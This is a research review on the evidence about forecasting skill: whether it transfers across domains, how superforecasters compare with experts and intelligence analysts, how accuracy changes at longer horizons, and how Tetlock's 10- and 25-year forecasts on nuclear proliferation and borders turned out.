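The most informative result on transfer may be Himmelstein and colleagues' finding that two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test. The carry-over rule gives a rough correlation from this result. If superforecasters are about 2.4 SD above the average test-taker in tournament skill, and scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of about 0.45 between tournament skill and test scores would put two-thirds of them in the top quarter. The true correlation could be lower, because ACE's volunteers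 were better educated than typical online recruits, which probably puts superforecasters more than 2.4 SD above the average test-taker. It could also be higher if superforecasters put less effort into a one-hour test than into a tournament. On that estimate, a tournament record is a useful but far from decisive guide to performance on a different sort of forecasting exercise.

### Specialists and educated outsiders

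Transferable forecasting skill would be less useful if subject experts could always do the forecasting instead. The classic study of such experts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), published before the tournaments began. Tetlock collected professionals' probability forecasts of events up to five years ahead. Mellers, Stone and colleagues give examples of questions that looked ahead from 1988, such as whether apartheid would end without violence, whether Mikhail Gorbachev would lose power in a coup, and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf. The experts struggled to beat simple statistical models, and sometimes even chance. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, which seems to describe the same research, this was true even in their own fields.

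Tetlock's main comparison was between PhD-level specialists forecasting their own area and similar specialists forecasting someone else's. He called the second group "dilettantes", a term he defined only in the last appendix. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. Readers often take the book to have shown that clever amateurs match experts. Leech and Yagudin (2022), who reviewed the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* for the research consultancy Arb, also remembered it that way until they checked. Like the one-factor result, the book supports the idea that general competence in political analysis carries over from one region to another. It also supports the idea that extra depth in a single region adds little, but it gives no reason to think that knowledge is unimportant.

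Tetlock also argued that thinking style matters more than specialism. He divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas. The foxes were less overconfident, and *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* concludes that they tend to outperform hedgehogs in forecasting competitions. But when Mellers, Stone and colleagues asked their 743 forecasters to place themselves on a five-point scale from fox to hedgehog, the answers had no significant relationship with accuracy. This is weak evidence against Tetlock's distinction, because a single self-rating is a crude measure of thinking style, but it does mean that forecasters' descriptions of themselves as foxes are not much evidence of their accuracy.

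### Proven forecasters and intelligence analysts

*Expert Political Judgment* did not include proven forecasters, because nobody had yet identified any. Leech and Yagudin looked for studies that compared such forecasters with experts. They were 99% confident that top forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but they found "surprisingly few" studies comparing them with subject experts. In several of those studies, the experts had aims other than accuracy, or there were too few of them for their average to be a good forecast.

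The best-known claim in this area is that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. It comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column in which David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. Later writers, including Mellers, Baker and colleagues, attributed the figure to a study of ACE's third season by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and others. That study found a large gap, but not between superforecasters and the average analyst.

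Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two managers at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, have since described what Goldstein compared in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*. They report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than an internal prediction market for intelligence analysts on 139 questions. The method pooled forecasts from both ordinary participants and superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and stronger psychological test results, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst. They also note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so he must have based his figure on something else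 or on very partial results.

Leech and Yagudin think the gap came partly from the way each side combined its forecasts. Prediction markets with few traders tend to be less accurate than a well-designed weighted average, and the analysts had only a market. Goldstein found that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Goldstein and his colleagues had also picked the winning method after seeing the results of about twenty methods, although several others came within 2% of it.

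There is an indirect argument on the other side. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that the superforecasters' own market in the fourth season did not differ significantly in accuracy from the weighted method on the same questions. If the weighted method beat the analysts' market by a third and a superforecaster market matches the weighted method, it should beat the analysts' market too, which would be a fair comparison of one market with another. But the argument combines results from two different seasons, and the absence of a significant difference does not prove that two methods are equally good.

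Even a clean result would have left it unclear what kind of expertise it tested. Christian Ruhl noted in a comment on the review that analysts specialize, while ACE questions covered the whole world. An expert on the Horn of Africa may have been trading on questions about the price of the rouble. If so, the analysts were also forecasting as generalists, and their secret information may not have helped them.

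*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* also tried to score analysts on their regular work. Readers assigned probabilities to the verbal forecasts in 41 intelligence reports on more than 30 regions, so that the results could be compared with prices in the analysts' market. But such scores depend on the reader. Leech and Yagudin cite the psychologist David Mandel's objection that the readers' average Brier scores for the reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 and correlated at 0.98 with the scores of the readers' own forecasts. The study may therefore have measured how good its readers were at forecasting.

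### Health, medicine and other fields

Outside geopolitics, health has the most relevant comparisons. The study that Leech and Yagudin rate as the best found that forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one study, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. Experts and superforecasters also performed about equally on the short-range questions in a 2022 tournament on existential risk.

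A near-tie is encouraging for transfer, because people without professional training in a subject did about as well as people who had it. But most of the forecasters in these comparisons were not superforecasters, as Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected in reply to the review. He thought it was more useful to ask how to combine forecasters and subject experts. Leech and Yagudin suggest instead that the best forecasters may not be hard to match. They give a one-in-three chance that subject knowledge, some basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly are enough.

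Pooling alone can make forecasts more accurate, as happened in the early months of COVID-19. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes 13 surveys of specialists in the United States, with 44 scorable questions between mid-February and mid-May 2020. The average of the specialists' probabilities ranked in the better half on 36 of the 44 questions, and over the whole period it did better than every specialist who answered at least ten surveys. No generalists took part, so the study cannot show which group was better, but it does show that a superforecaster team's pooled forecast would have an advantage over any single epidemiologist's, even if the team's members knew no more and reasoned no better than she did.

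In another pandemic study, *Politicizing mask-wearing*, people predicted how well various interventions would persuade Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. Academics and practitioners made smaller errors than other participants. This analysis was exploratory, and the other participants were not people with forecasting records, so it is evidence only that experts predict better than non-experts.

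Expertise can also mislead. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, specialists estimated the chance that repeating a laboratory experiment would produce the same result. They scored worse on studies in their own specialty (an average Brier score of 0.61) than on studies from elsewhere in the field (0.52), though the difference was small enough to be chance (95% interval −0.01 to 0.15). Both scores are worse than answering 50% every time would give, whichever version of the Brier score the researchers used. Specialists were more optimistic about their own area, where 63% of their forecasts were at 75% or above, compared with 51% elsewhere.

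These results suggest that knowledge helps until a person understands the question and can find the relevant evidence, and that other things then matter more, such as knowing the base rate and having no stake in the answer. Reaching that point may take much more knowledge in technical fields. Leech and Yagudin think, with 40% confidence, that expertise in machine learning could help forecasters a lot, because predicting what larger models will be able to do requires understanding how they work. They recommend looking for competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting, then picking the most accurate.

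### Why feedback matters

Mellers, Baker and colleagues list weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as very well calibrated professionals. They also list groups whose predictions researchers have found to be inaccurate, including parole officers, judges, investment managers and politicians. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explained the contrast by arguing that, to develop a skill, people need an environment regular enough to learn from and repeated chances to practise and find out how they did.

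Forecasters need many forecasts to notice that they are miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster says 70% for events that happen 55% of the time. If she were calibrated, luck alone would move the observed frequency over *n* such forecasts by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*). Her 15-point error is twice that size only after about 37 forecasts. A weather forecaster who says 70% once a week will reach that number in nine months. An ACE forecaster who answers 60 questions a year, and says 70% on one in ten of them, will need about six years. She can detect the problem sooner if she notices that she is overconfident at 80% and 90% as well. Someone who forecasts only coups in one country may never make enough forecasts to detect it.

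Frequent feedback helps to explain why the tournament produced measurable skill in a field where experts had done poorly. Mellers, Stone and colleagues note that geopolitics has several features usually associated with bad judgment, including long delays before people learn the outcome. But their forecasters received a Brier score each time a question closed, and they answered an average of 121 questions over two years.

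Intelligence analysts have traditionally worked without this kind of feedback. They often word their judgments too vaguely to be scored, and according to Mellers, Stone and colleagues, their lessons tend to come from scandals. After the attacks of September 2001, critics blamed analysts for missing a threat, which pushed them towards raising alarms. The mistaken reports of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq then pushed them away from it. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, observe that the US intelligence community does not systematically check the accuracy of its estimates.

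Intelligence analysts may forecast better than this suggests. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports, 2,013 of which used probability words that they could translate into numbers. Those forecasts had very good calibration and discrimination, and their main fault was underconfidence. The result covers only forecasts worded clearly enough to score, which may be the better ones. Still, it suggests that people can become calibrated without a leaderboard.

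Good calibration in one job may not carry over to another. The weather forecasters, bridge players and bookmakers earned their reputation in their own fields, where they see the same kind of event again and again. A meteorologist has learned what a 70% chance of rain looks like, but that doesn't help her judge a 70% chance of a ceasefire. She may also have learned habits that transfer better, such as starting from the base rate and using the whole probability scale.

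The Good Judgment Project trained forecasters in methods that were not specific to any country or topic. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the modules covered comparing a case with several classes of similar cases, averaging the predictions of models, polls and expert panels, extending trends, and avoiding overconfidence. Trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones in each year of the tournament, on questions that were new each time. This modest gain reflects everything the modules taught, so training in calibration may account for only part of it. The gain was also measured only on the kind of questions the project designed the training for. A similar benefit on epidemics or new technology seems likely, since the same methods apply, but the tournament could not test it.

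## How does accuracy change as forecasts look further ahead?

A longer horizon may make questions harder, so that everyone's score gets worse, and the best forecasters may also lose their lead over the rest. Most of the data concern the first effect, but anyone choosing an adviser on the distant future needs to know about the second.

### A quantity that drifts at random

Suppose a price moves up or down each year by an unpredictable amount, with no trend and no tendency to return to old levels. Its typical yearly move (the standard deviation) is one unit, and it is now two units below some threshold. How likely is it to be above the threshold on a given future date?

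A price's ups and downs partly cancel, so its typical distance from where it started grows with the square root of time, from one unit after 1 year to two units after 4 years and four after 16. A threshold two units above the starting price is therefore 2 standard deviations away after 1 year, 1 after 4 years and half of one after 16. If the moves follow a bell curve, the chances of finishing above it are about 2%, 16% and 31%.

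A perfect forecaster would state these probabilities. Someone who correctly says *p* should expect a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), so her expected score rises from 0.02 to 0.13 to 0.21. Over still longer periods it approaches 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Her calibration stays perfect, but she loses discrimination because the chance of finishing above the threshold approaches 50% whether prices start well below or well above it.

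Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six simple statistical models on long annual records of 10 economic variables from up to 18 countries. For variables that seem to wander without returning to an average, a random-drift model was reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, but not 50 years ahead.

Accuracy doesn't fall on every question as forecasts look further ahead. Some variables return to an average, so uncertainty about them stops growing after a while. Questions about whether something will happen before a deadline can even become easy again as the deadline moves further away. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it has happened reaches 50% after about 69 years, when the question is hardest to forecast, and 95% after 300 years.

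We can't infer how imperfect forecasters compare with each other from the perfect forecaster's worsening score. Suppose Clara knows the current price but wrongly believes that it rises by a quarter of a unit a year. David knows there is no trend, but his information is out of date, so he thinks the price is only one unit below the threshold. The table gives their expected Brier scores.

| Horizon | True chance | Perfect forecaster | Clara (wrong trend) | David (wrong starting point) |
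|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4 years | 16% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 16 years | 31% | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Clara would win a tournament of one-year questions, but at 16 years she does worse than someone who always says 50%. Her error about the trend grows every year, whereas David's one-unit error about today's price matters less over time because it becomes small compared with the price's random movement. Real rankings will be more stable than this one if people who keep up with the news also tend to judge trends well, but we would need data to know whether they do.

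### From weeks to about a year

Forecasts on a single question usually improve as the date approaches. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, average accuracy on questions that stayed open for at least 12 weeks rose steadily until they closed. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, attribute this to more and better information. Forecasters can see the current situation more clearly and check their ideas about what drives events against what has happened since. More information can occasionally make forecasts worse, by overloading people or drawing their attention to noise.

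The best forecasters kept a large lead at the longest horizons that the Good Judgment Project could test. According to Tetlock's book, as quoted by AI Impacts, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate over all four years than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. In a later seminar, Tetlock said that superforecasters looking 400 days ahead did about as well as regular people looking about 80 days ahead, though AI Impacts found the accompanying graph hard to interpret.

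If regular forecasters do worse at 300 days than at 100, then superforecasters must also have been ahead of them at 300. In the second-year results from Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, superforecasters led trained regular teams by 0.15 on the 0-to-2 scale in a question's first week and by 0.09 in its last. So their lead was at least as large when the question's end was further away.

The 300-day result must come from an unusual minority of questions, though, because questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average. AI Impacts also warns that the result might not hold for other kinds of question, since information about the weather is useful for days and information about the climate for decades.

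How organizers score forecasts also affects who ranks highest. If a forecaster's score is an average that starts from her first forecast, she can improve it by waiting until the answer is nearly clear. Filling in the group's average for the days she missed only partly fixes this, because the group also improves over time. Schuler and colleagues propose giving later errors more weight, reasoning that an error made once the question has become easy is a stronger sign of poor judgment.

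Schuler and colleagues applied several scoring rules to 414,168 scores from 9,694 people on 498 tournament questions. Rules that accounted for timing ranked people differently from the plain Brier score, and the results suggested that training and teamwork may not improve foresight as the researchers define it. For picking long-range forecasters, though, giving extra weight to the final weeks seems backwards, because the earliest forecasts on each question are the most like long-range forecasts.

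### Beyond a year

Few public records cover longer horizons. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, analysed hobbyists' probability forecasts from two websites. On PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, anyone can write a question or judge its outcome. Metaculus, which opened in 2015, has stricter rules and moderators who decide how questions resolve.

The PredictionBook data contained 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 people on 14,033 questions. Accuracy appeared to get better at longer horizons.

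| Time from forecast to outcome | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

More active forecasters did better. The 615 people who made a single forecast scored 0.245, barely better than always forecasting 50%, while the 76 people who made more than 100 scored 0.153. All groups forecast about equally far ahead, at 300 to 350 days on average, so horizon does not explain the gap. The less active forecasters may have known less or chosen harder questions.

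Dillon also compared the groups' calibration on forecasts more than a year ahead. In every group, events happened less often than people had forecast. The error was especially large when people who had made fewer than five forecasts gave chances above 60%, but there were only 106 such forecasts. This is weak evidence that experienced forecasters keep some advantage beyond a year. It covers only calibration, and because it compares groups, it cannot show whether the best individuals at short range were also the best at long range.

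The overestimation grew as forecasts looked further ahead. Dillon fitted a correction to half of the forecasts by people who had made at least 25. The correction would lower a 50% forecast to about 45% if the outcome was less than a year away, and to 32% if it was more than five years away. Dillon advises caution because the corrected long-range forecasts were still poorly calibrated on the other half of the data.

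One explanation is that people ignore base rates when asked whether a specific, plausible-sounding event will happen. Dillon admits feeling reluctant to give a probability below 10% when an event was far off and seemed possible.

Dillon had access only to the Metaculus community's combined forecasts, on 798 yes-or-no questions. These forecasts were slightly less accurate when they looked further ahead. The average score, where lower is better, was 0.151 for forecasts less than a year ahead, 0.167 for one to two years, and 0.169 for more than two years. Without individual forecasts, the data cannot show who was most accurate at each range.

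### Easier questions at longer horizons

PredictionBook forecasts scored better at five years ahead than at one, probably because the long-range questions were easier. In the samples that Dillon used to check calibration, 44% of forecasts more than five years ahead gave a chance below about 10%, compared with 27% of forecasts less than a year ahead. Low forecasts on events that rarely happen earn good scores. A site's long-range questions may also cover different topics from its short-range ones. Dillon left out the betting site PredictIt because most of its questions lasting over a year asked whether some named person would run for president.

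A change in the mix of questions can reverse a trend. Suppose forecasts about rare events score 0.05 at short range and 0.09 at long range, while forecasts about evenly balanced events score 0.15 and 0.24, with lower scores being better. Accuracy is worse at long range for both kinds, but if rare events make up 20% of the short-range questions and 80% of the long-range ones, the average score improves from 0.13 to 0.12. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Dillon considers it a very plausible explanation for the PredictionBook result.

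Dillon's way of measuring horizon may have added to the problem. He counted the time from each forecast until its question resolved. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen within six years, each with a 40% chance. If the 40 events that happen are spread evenly over the six years, about 33 of those questions resolve in the first five years and go into the shorter-range groups. The 60 questions about events that don't happen resolve only at the deadline. The group for more than five years then contains 60 questions that resolved "no" and about 7 that resolved "yes", so a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 40% every time would seem to have overestimated badly. Her score in that group would also look better than it should, at 0.18 instead of 0.24.

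This could explain part of the overestimation on both sites and part of the good long-range scores on PredictionBook. The size of the effect depends on how many questions had this kind of deadline rather than a fixed date.

Scoring a set of questions before all of them resolve can cause a similar distortion. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, of which only 69 had resolved by June 2023. Any early analysis of such a set reflects accuracy on its short-range questions more than on its long-range ones.

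Staff at Open Philanthropy often attach predictions to the grants they recommend, such as a 70% chance that a charity will have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the 743 predictions that staff had scored as true or false, and found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon. About half of all the predictions had horizons of two years or less, and 13% had horizons of four years or more. Prieto suggests that staff may avoid long-range forecasts on things that seem especially hard to predict, which could hide a drop in accuracy at longer horizons.

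The flat trend may also reflect a low starting point, since forecasts only slightly better than always saying 50% at short range have little accuracy to lose at long range. The average score was 0.217, and always saying 50%, roughly the share of predicted events that happened, would have earned 0.25. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated but poorly separated events that happened from those that didn't, perhaps because staff usually spent only seconds or minutes on each one. The staff who made the predictions also generally judged whether they had come true, which may have made the scores look better than they should.

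### What prediction markets add

Newer data come from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests a 70% chance. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts to measure whether prices were too close to 50% or too far from it. It reports this as a slope, where 1 is about right and higher values mean that prices are too close to 50%.

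On Kalshi, the average calibration slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before the outcome to 1.32 more than a month before it. At a slope of 1.32, events priced at 70 cents happen about 75% of the time. More than a month out, the slope was 1.73 for politics, 1.74 for sports and 0.96 for entertainment, so the average at each horizon depends on which subjects people were trading. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation between slopes is noise.

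At long range, forecasters on the hobbyist sites overestimated the chances of events they considered likely, while market prices for likely events were too low. A correction that improves long-range forecasts on one platform could therefore make them worse on another.

Prediction markets are less accurate on distant questions partly because traders' money is tied up until the contracts pay out. A trader who is certain that a 90-cent contract will pay $1 earns 11%, which is excellent over a month but only about 3.6% a year over three years. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains that traders with better uses for their money avoid distant questions, which leaves fewer people to correct a wrong price. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, which reduces the problem. Because long-range market prices are less accurate,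 beating them is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than beating short-range ones.

### Whether the ranking survives

Comparing forecasts on the same question at different dates avoids the problem of easier long-range questions. Dillon cites evidence that PredictionBook forecasts on any one question tended to be less accurate the further ahead people made them. But these comparisons can cover only the period when a question is open, and different people may make the early and late forecasts.

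Another solution is to ask the same kind of question at several fixed horizons, so that the subject stays the same while the horizon changes. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test comparing AI systems with people, asked for forecasts of published data series at eight horizons, and had results for four of them (7, 30, 90 and 180 days). Superforecasters beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best AI model tested at the time but now long out of date, at all of these except 90 days. That single reversal could easily be noise.

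Rankings can also change with horizon. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares AI models with market prices at different times before an event. Some models were more accurate than the market further from the event, but the market beat them all close to it because it absorbed breaking news faster. This resembles Clara's advantage over David, since keeping up with events matters most when little time is left.

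The table shows what each kind of evidence can test.

| Evidence | Longest horizons | Same questions at several horizons? | Individuals compared across horizons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, quoted by AI Impacts | 300 to 400 days | Partly | No, only groups |
| PredictionBook, by Rethink Priorities | Over 5 years | No | No, only groups |
| Metaculus, by Rethink Priorities | Over 2 years | Partly | No, only the crowd |
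| Grant predictions, by Prieto | Over 4 years | No | No |
| Kalshi and Polymarket, by Le | Over a month | Partly | No, only prices |
| *ForecastBench* | 180 days | Yes | No, only groups |

None of these studies shows that individual forecasters keep their ranking at horizons beyond about a year. Among the tournament studies, Mellers, Stone and colleagues came closest, finding a single factor when they grouped questions by duration, but their "long" questions lasted little more than a year. Tetlock's earlier research included forecasts five years ahead. Experts' accuracy fell towards chance at that range, which suggests that even a forecaster who remained better than others might be little better than chance.

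The PredictionBook records could support a direct comparison of each person's short-range and long-range accuracy. The 76 most active people made 68% of the forecasts, and the mix of users was similar at every horizon, so these people would have averaged roughly 60 forecasts each at one to three years ahead and 12 at more than five.

Measuring skill requires comparing people who answered the same questions, and PredictionBook averaged only 3.4 forecasts per question. Someone who wrote herself easy long-range questions would look like a skilled long-range forecaster, and those questions would have too few other forecasts to show whether she was skilled or the questions were easy.

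## How did forecasts made for 10 and 25 years ahead turn out?

Tetlock collected the 1988 and 1997 forecasts about nuclear powers and borders while gathering the expert forecasts behind *Expert Political Judgment*. The forecasters all answered nearly the same questions for several fixed horizons, so the data avoid PredictionBook's main weakness. The last of the 25-year questions resolved in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues, who scored the answers, say the original project asked 25-year questions only sporadically because few people at the time expected to find any skill that far ahead.

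### The questions and the forecasters

In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would officially declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list of 21. Most candidates were states with a current or abandoned weapons programme, such as Pakistan or South Africa, or states that could plausibly start one. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders, such as whether Canada would lose territory to a secessionist movement or whether the boundary between Russia and Ukraine would move.

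The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to avoid questions that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb, or too hard, such as who would be US president in 25 years. They kept only subjects on which between 5% and 25% of cases had changed over 25 years.

The study counted people as experts if they worked on the subject. In 1988, four of the 13 participants said that a good part of their career had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997, 11 of the 34 rated themselves highly on a similar question, which told them to do so only if they had written on the topic, and nine qualified as experts on borders in the same way. The others were highly educated generalists. Everyone worked fast, and most finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, or roughly a minute per probability.

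### Nuclear weapons

Three candidates declared themselves nuclear powers. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so the three declarations produced five "yes" answers at 25 years. The table gives average Brier scores (on the 0-to-1 scale) for both subjects, alongside two simple baselines.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
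|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Always forecasting the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Always forecasting 0% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders:** experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always forecasting the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Always forecasting 0% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

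Across the 5-, 10- and 25-year horizons, the nuclear experts' average error was 0.034 and the non-experts' was 0.057, a difference of 0.40 SD. Five years was too short for anyone to show much skill, because only one of the 42 questions (Pakistan, on the 1997 list) resolved "yes" by then. At 10 years the experts' error was about a third of what forecasting the base rate would have produced, and at 25 years it was about half. The non-experts also did better than the base rate at 10 and 25 years, but by less.

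Almost all of the experts' lead came from discrimination, the ability to tell states that would declare from those that would not. Both groups were well calibrated, but at 25 years the experts gave an average chance of 72% to the states that went on to declare and 9% to the others, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts put the chance of a declaration above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), compared with 45% for non-experts (37 of 83). Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would instead exaggerate the danger they study.

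The statistical test overstates the strength of the evidence for this result. It compares the two groups across 126 combinations of candidate and horizon as if each were separate evidence, but six of them are for Pakistan alone. Pakistan also tested right after India, so their declarations were hardly independent. Judging from the published averages, roughly half of the experts' lead at 25 years came from giving higher chances to the three states that declared, and half from giving lower chances to the rest. The first half therefore depends on forecasts for three countries by at most 15 experts.

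Another worry is that history could easily have gone differently. The researchers judged an Iranian bomb to be the only serious alternative. When they rescored the forecasts as though Iran had acquired nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022, the experts' lead grew slightly, to 0.43 SD. When they did the same for Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia as well, everyone's error rose sharply, but the experts were still 0.36 SD ahead.

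One expert's explanation from 1997 suggests where the lead came from. The expert worried most about South Asia and North Korea, thought India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and put North Korea 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon nine years later. Tetlock and colleagues think forecasters might reproduce such forecasts by answering a few questions: whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is threatened, whether allies or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could make it stop. The answers change slowly, so they probably help more on a 25-year question than checking the news every morning.

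### Borders

The nine border questions that resolved "yes" within 25 years included ones on Sudan and on Russia's boundaries with Georgia and Ukraine. The experts had no advantage here, averaging 0.097 over the three horizons against 0.092 for the non-experts, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Both groups did better than the base rate, but their advantage shrank at longer horizons. Their error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five years and only about an eighth lower at 25. Each extra year added about 0.005 to the error on border questions and 0.002 on questions about nuclear weapons. Over the 20 years between the shortest and longest forecasts, that adds up to about 0.10 and 0.04.

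Expertise helped with the nuclear forecasts but not the border forecasts. Hurried working conditions don't fully explain the difference, because the nuclear experts were hurried too. Tetlock and colleagues find it more plausible that the engineering needed for a bomb follows much better understood principles than the politics that moves a border. The border experts had written about secession, civil war or boundary disputes in general, so they may not have known Ethiopia or the Caucasus in detail. That may also have mattered, but nine people are too few to say whether better-matched specialists would have done better.

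On both subjects, the average of enough people's probabilities beat both the base rate and the typical individual at every horizon, and averaging helped most at 25 years. A more complex method, which gives extra weight to private information inferred from people's disagreements, did better than the plain average at 5 and 10 years but slightly worse at 25. The researchers suggest that people may still have had different useful knowledge about the next decade, whereas their disagreements about 25 years ahead were mostly noise, which averaging removes.

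### How people let risk add up

Asking one person about several horizons also makes it possible to check whether the answers fit together. If an event has the chance *f* of happening in each period, and what happens in one period doesn't affect the next, then its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If the risk stays constant, a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war becomes 63% over a century. Similarly, a 10% chance in the first five years becomes 19% over 10 years and 41% over 25.

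The forecasters were at least right to raise their estimates for longer periods, by an average of 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and another 8 between 10 and 25. Tetlock and colleagues calculated what each five-year forecast implied for the longer periods, first by compounding the probability and then by adding it up. For example, someone who gave 20%, 50% and 80% for 5, 10 and 25 years should have given 20%, 36% and 67% by compounding, or 20%, 40% and 100% by adding. The actual forecasts differed from the compounded figures by an average of 8 points and from the added figures by 10.

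When people gave a five-year chance of 10% or more, their estimates for longer periods were mostly lower than the figures you get by compounding that chance, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first answer. The nuclear experts came closest to the compounded figures. They were also the more accurate group on nuclear questions, so logical consistency and accuracy went together there, but one group on one subject is weak evidence.

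The answer scale weakens this comparison. It allowed only multiples of 10%, and 65% of all the answers were 0%. Since a longer horizon can't lower the chance that something has happened, at least 65% of the five-year answers must have been 0%, and from 0% both rules predict 0% at every longer horizon. The comparison can therefore tell the rules apart in only about a third of cases. Rounding could also make a careful forecaster's answers look wrong. Suppose she believed the chance was 3% over five years, which compounds to 6% over 10 and 14% over 25. Rounded to the nearest step, as the instructions required, her answers would be 0%, 10% and 10%, and the last two would count as mistakes under the formula.

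### The chance of nuclear war

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, over periods ending as late as 2097. These are their average answers.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Non-experts | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in war during the two forecast periods that ended by 2022, so the experts have the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06 for the non-experts (lower is better). A single war would have put the non-experts ahead, with 0.73 against 0.85 if it had come before 2007 and 0.37 against 0.40 if it had come between 2007 and 2022. People who thought nuclear deterrence was robust also scored better than those who thought it was fragile, with a correlation of about 0.5, and a single war would have reversed that too.

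Experts and non-experts gave almost the same estimates for 2047 and 2097, so Tetlock and colleagues could not use the forecasters' records to decide whose estimates deserved more trust, as they had hoped to do.

The two groups may have reached 40% and 42% for quite different reasons, so their agreement may not be a real consensus. A constant 5% chance per decade compounds to 12%, 23% and 40% over 25, 50 and 100 years, which is close to what the experts said. The non-experts' 13% per decade would compound to 29%, 50% and 75%, far above their actual answers. They may have thought the danger would fade, or they may have stayed too close to their first estimate. Part of the gap comes from averaging, because the non-experts disagreed with each other much more than the experts did, and an average that includes people who said 0% rises more slowly than the compounding formula implies.

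### Skeptics, meliorists and the missing comparison

Tetlock and colleagues present the study as a contest between two schools of thought. "Radical skeptics" think that forecasting world politics decades ahead is futile, because tiny events can change the course of history and any apparent success is luck. "Moderate meliorists" think that some subjects are predictable for some time, and that skilled people can identify them.

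The results partly support both sides. To make the dispute testable, the researchers suggest that each side commit in advance to how large an advantage it expects experts to have. In their example, the skeptics predict no advantage beyond five years, with a margin of error of 0.1 SD, and the meliorists predict an advantage of 0.20 SD, with a margin of 0.15. The nuclear experts' lead of 0.40 SD differs from the skeptics' prediction by four times their margin, and from the meliorists' prediction by a little over one times theirs. The border result would support the skeptics. But the researchers invented these predictions after seeing the data, and a real skeptic might object first to the choice of questions, which the researchers admit favoured the forecasters.

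They also fitted a curve to the scores to project accuracy beyond 25 years. On this projection, the nuclear experts would still do better than someone who always says 50% when forecasting 100 years ahead, while both groups of border forecasters would fall to that level at just over 50 years. But always saying 50% is an easy rule to beat on rare events, since always saying 0% beats it too.

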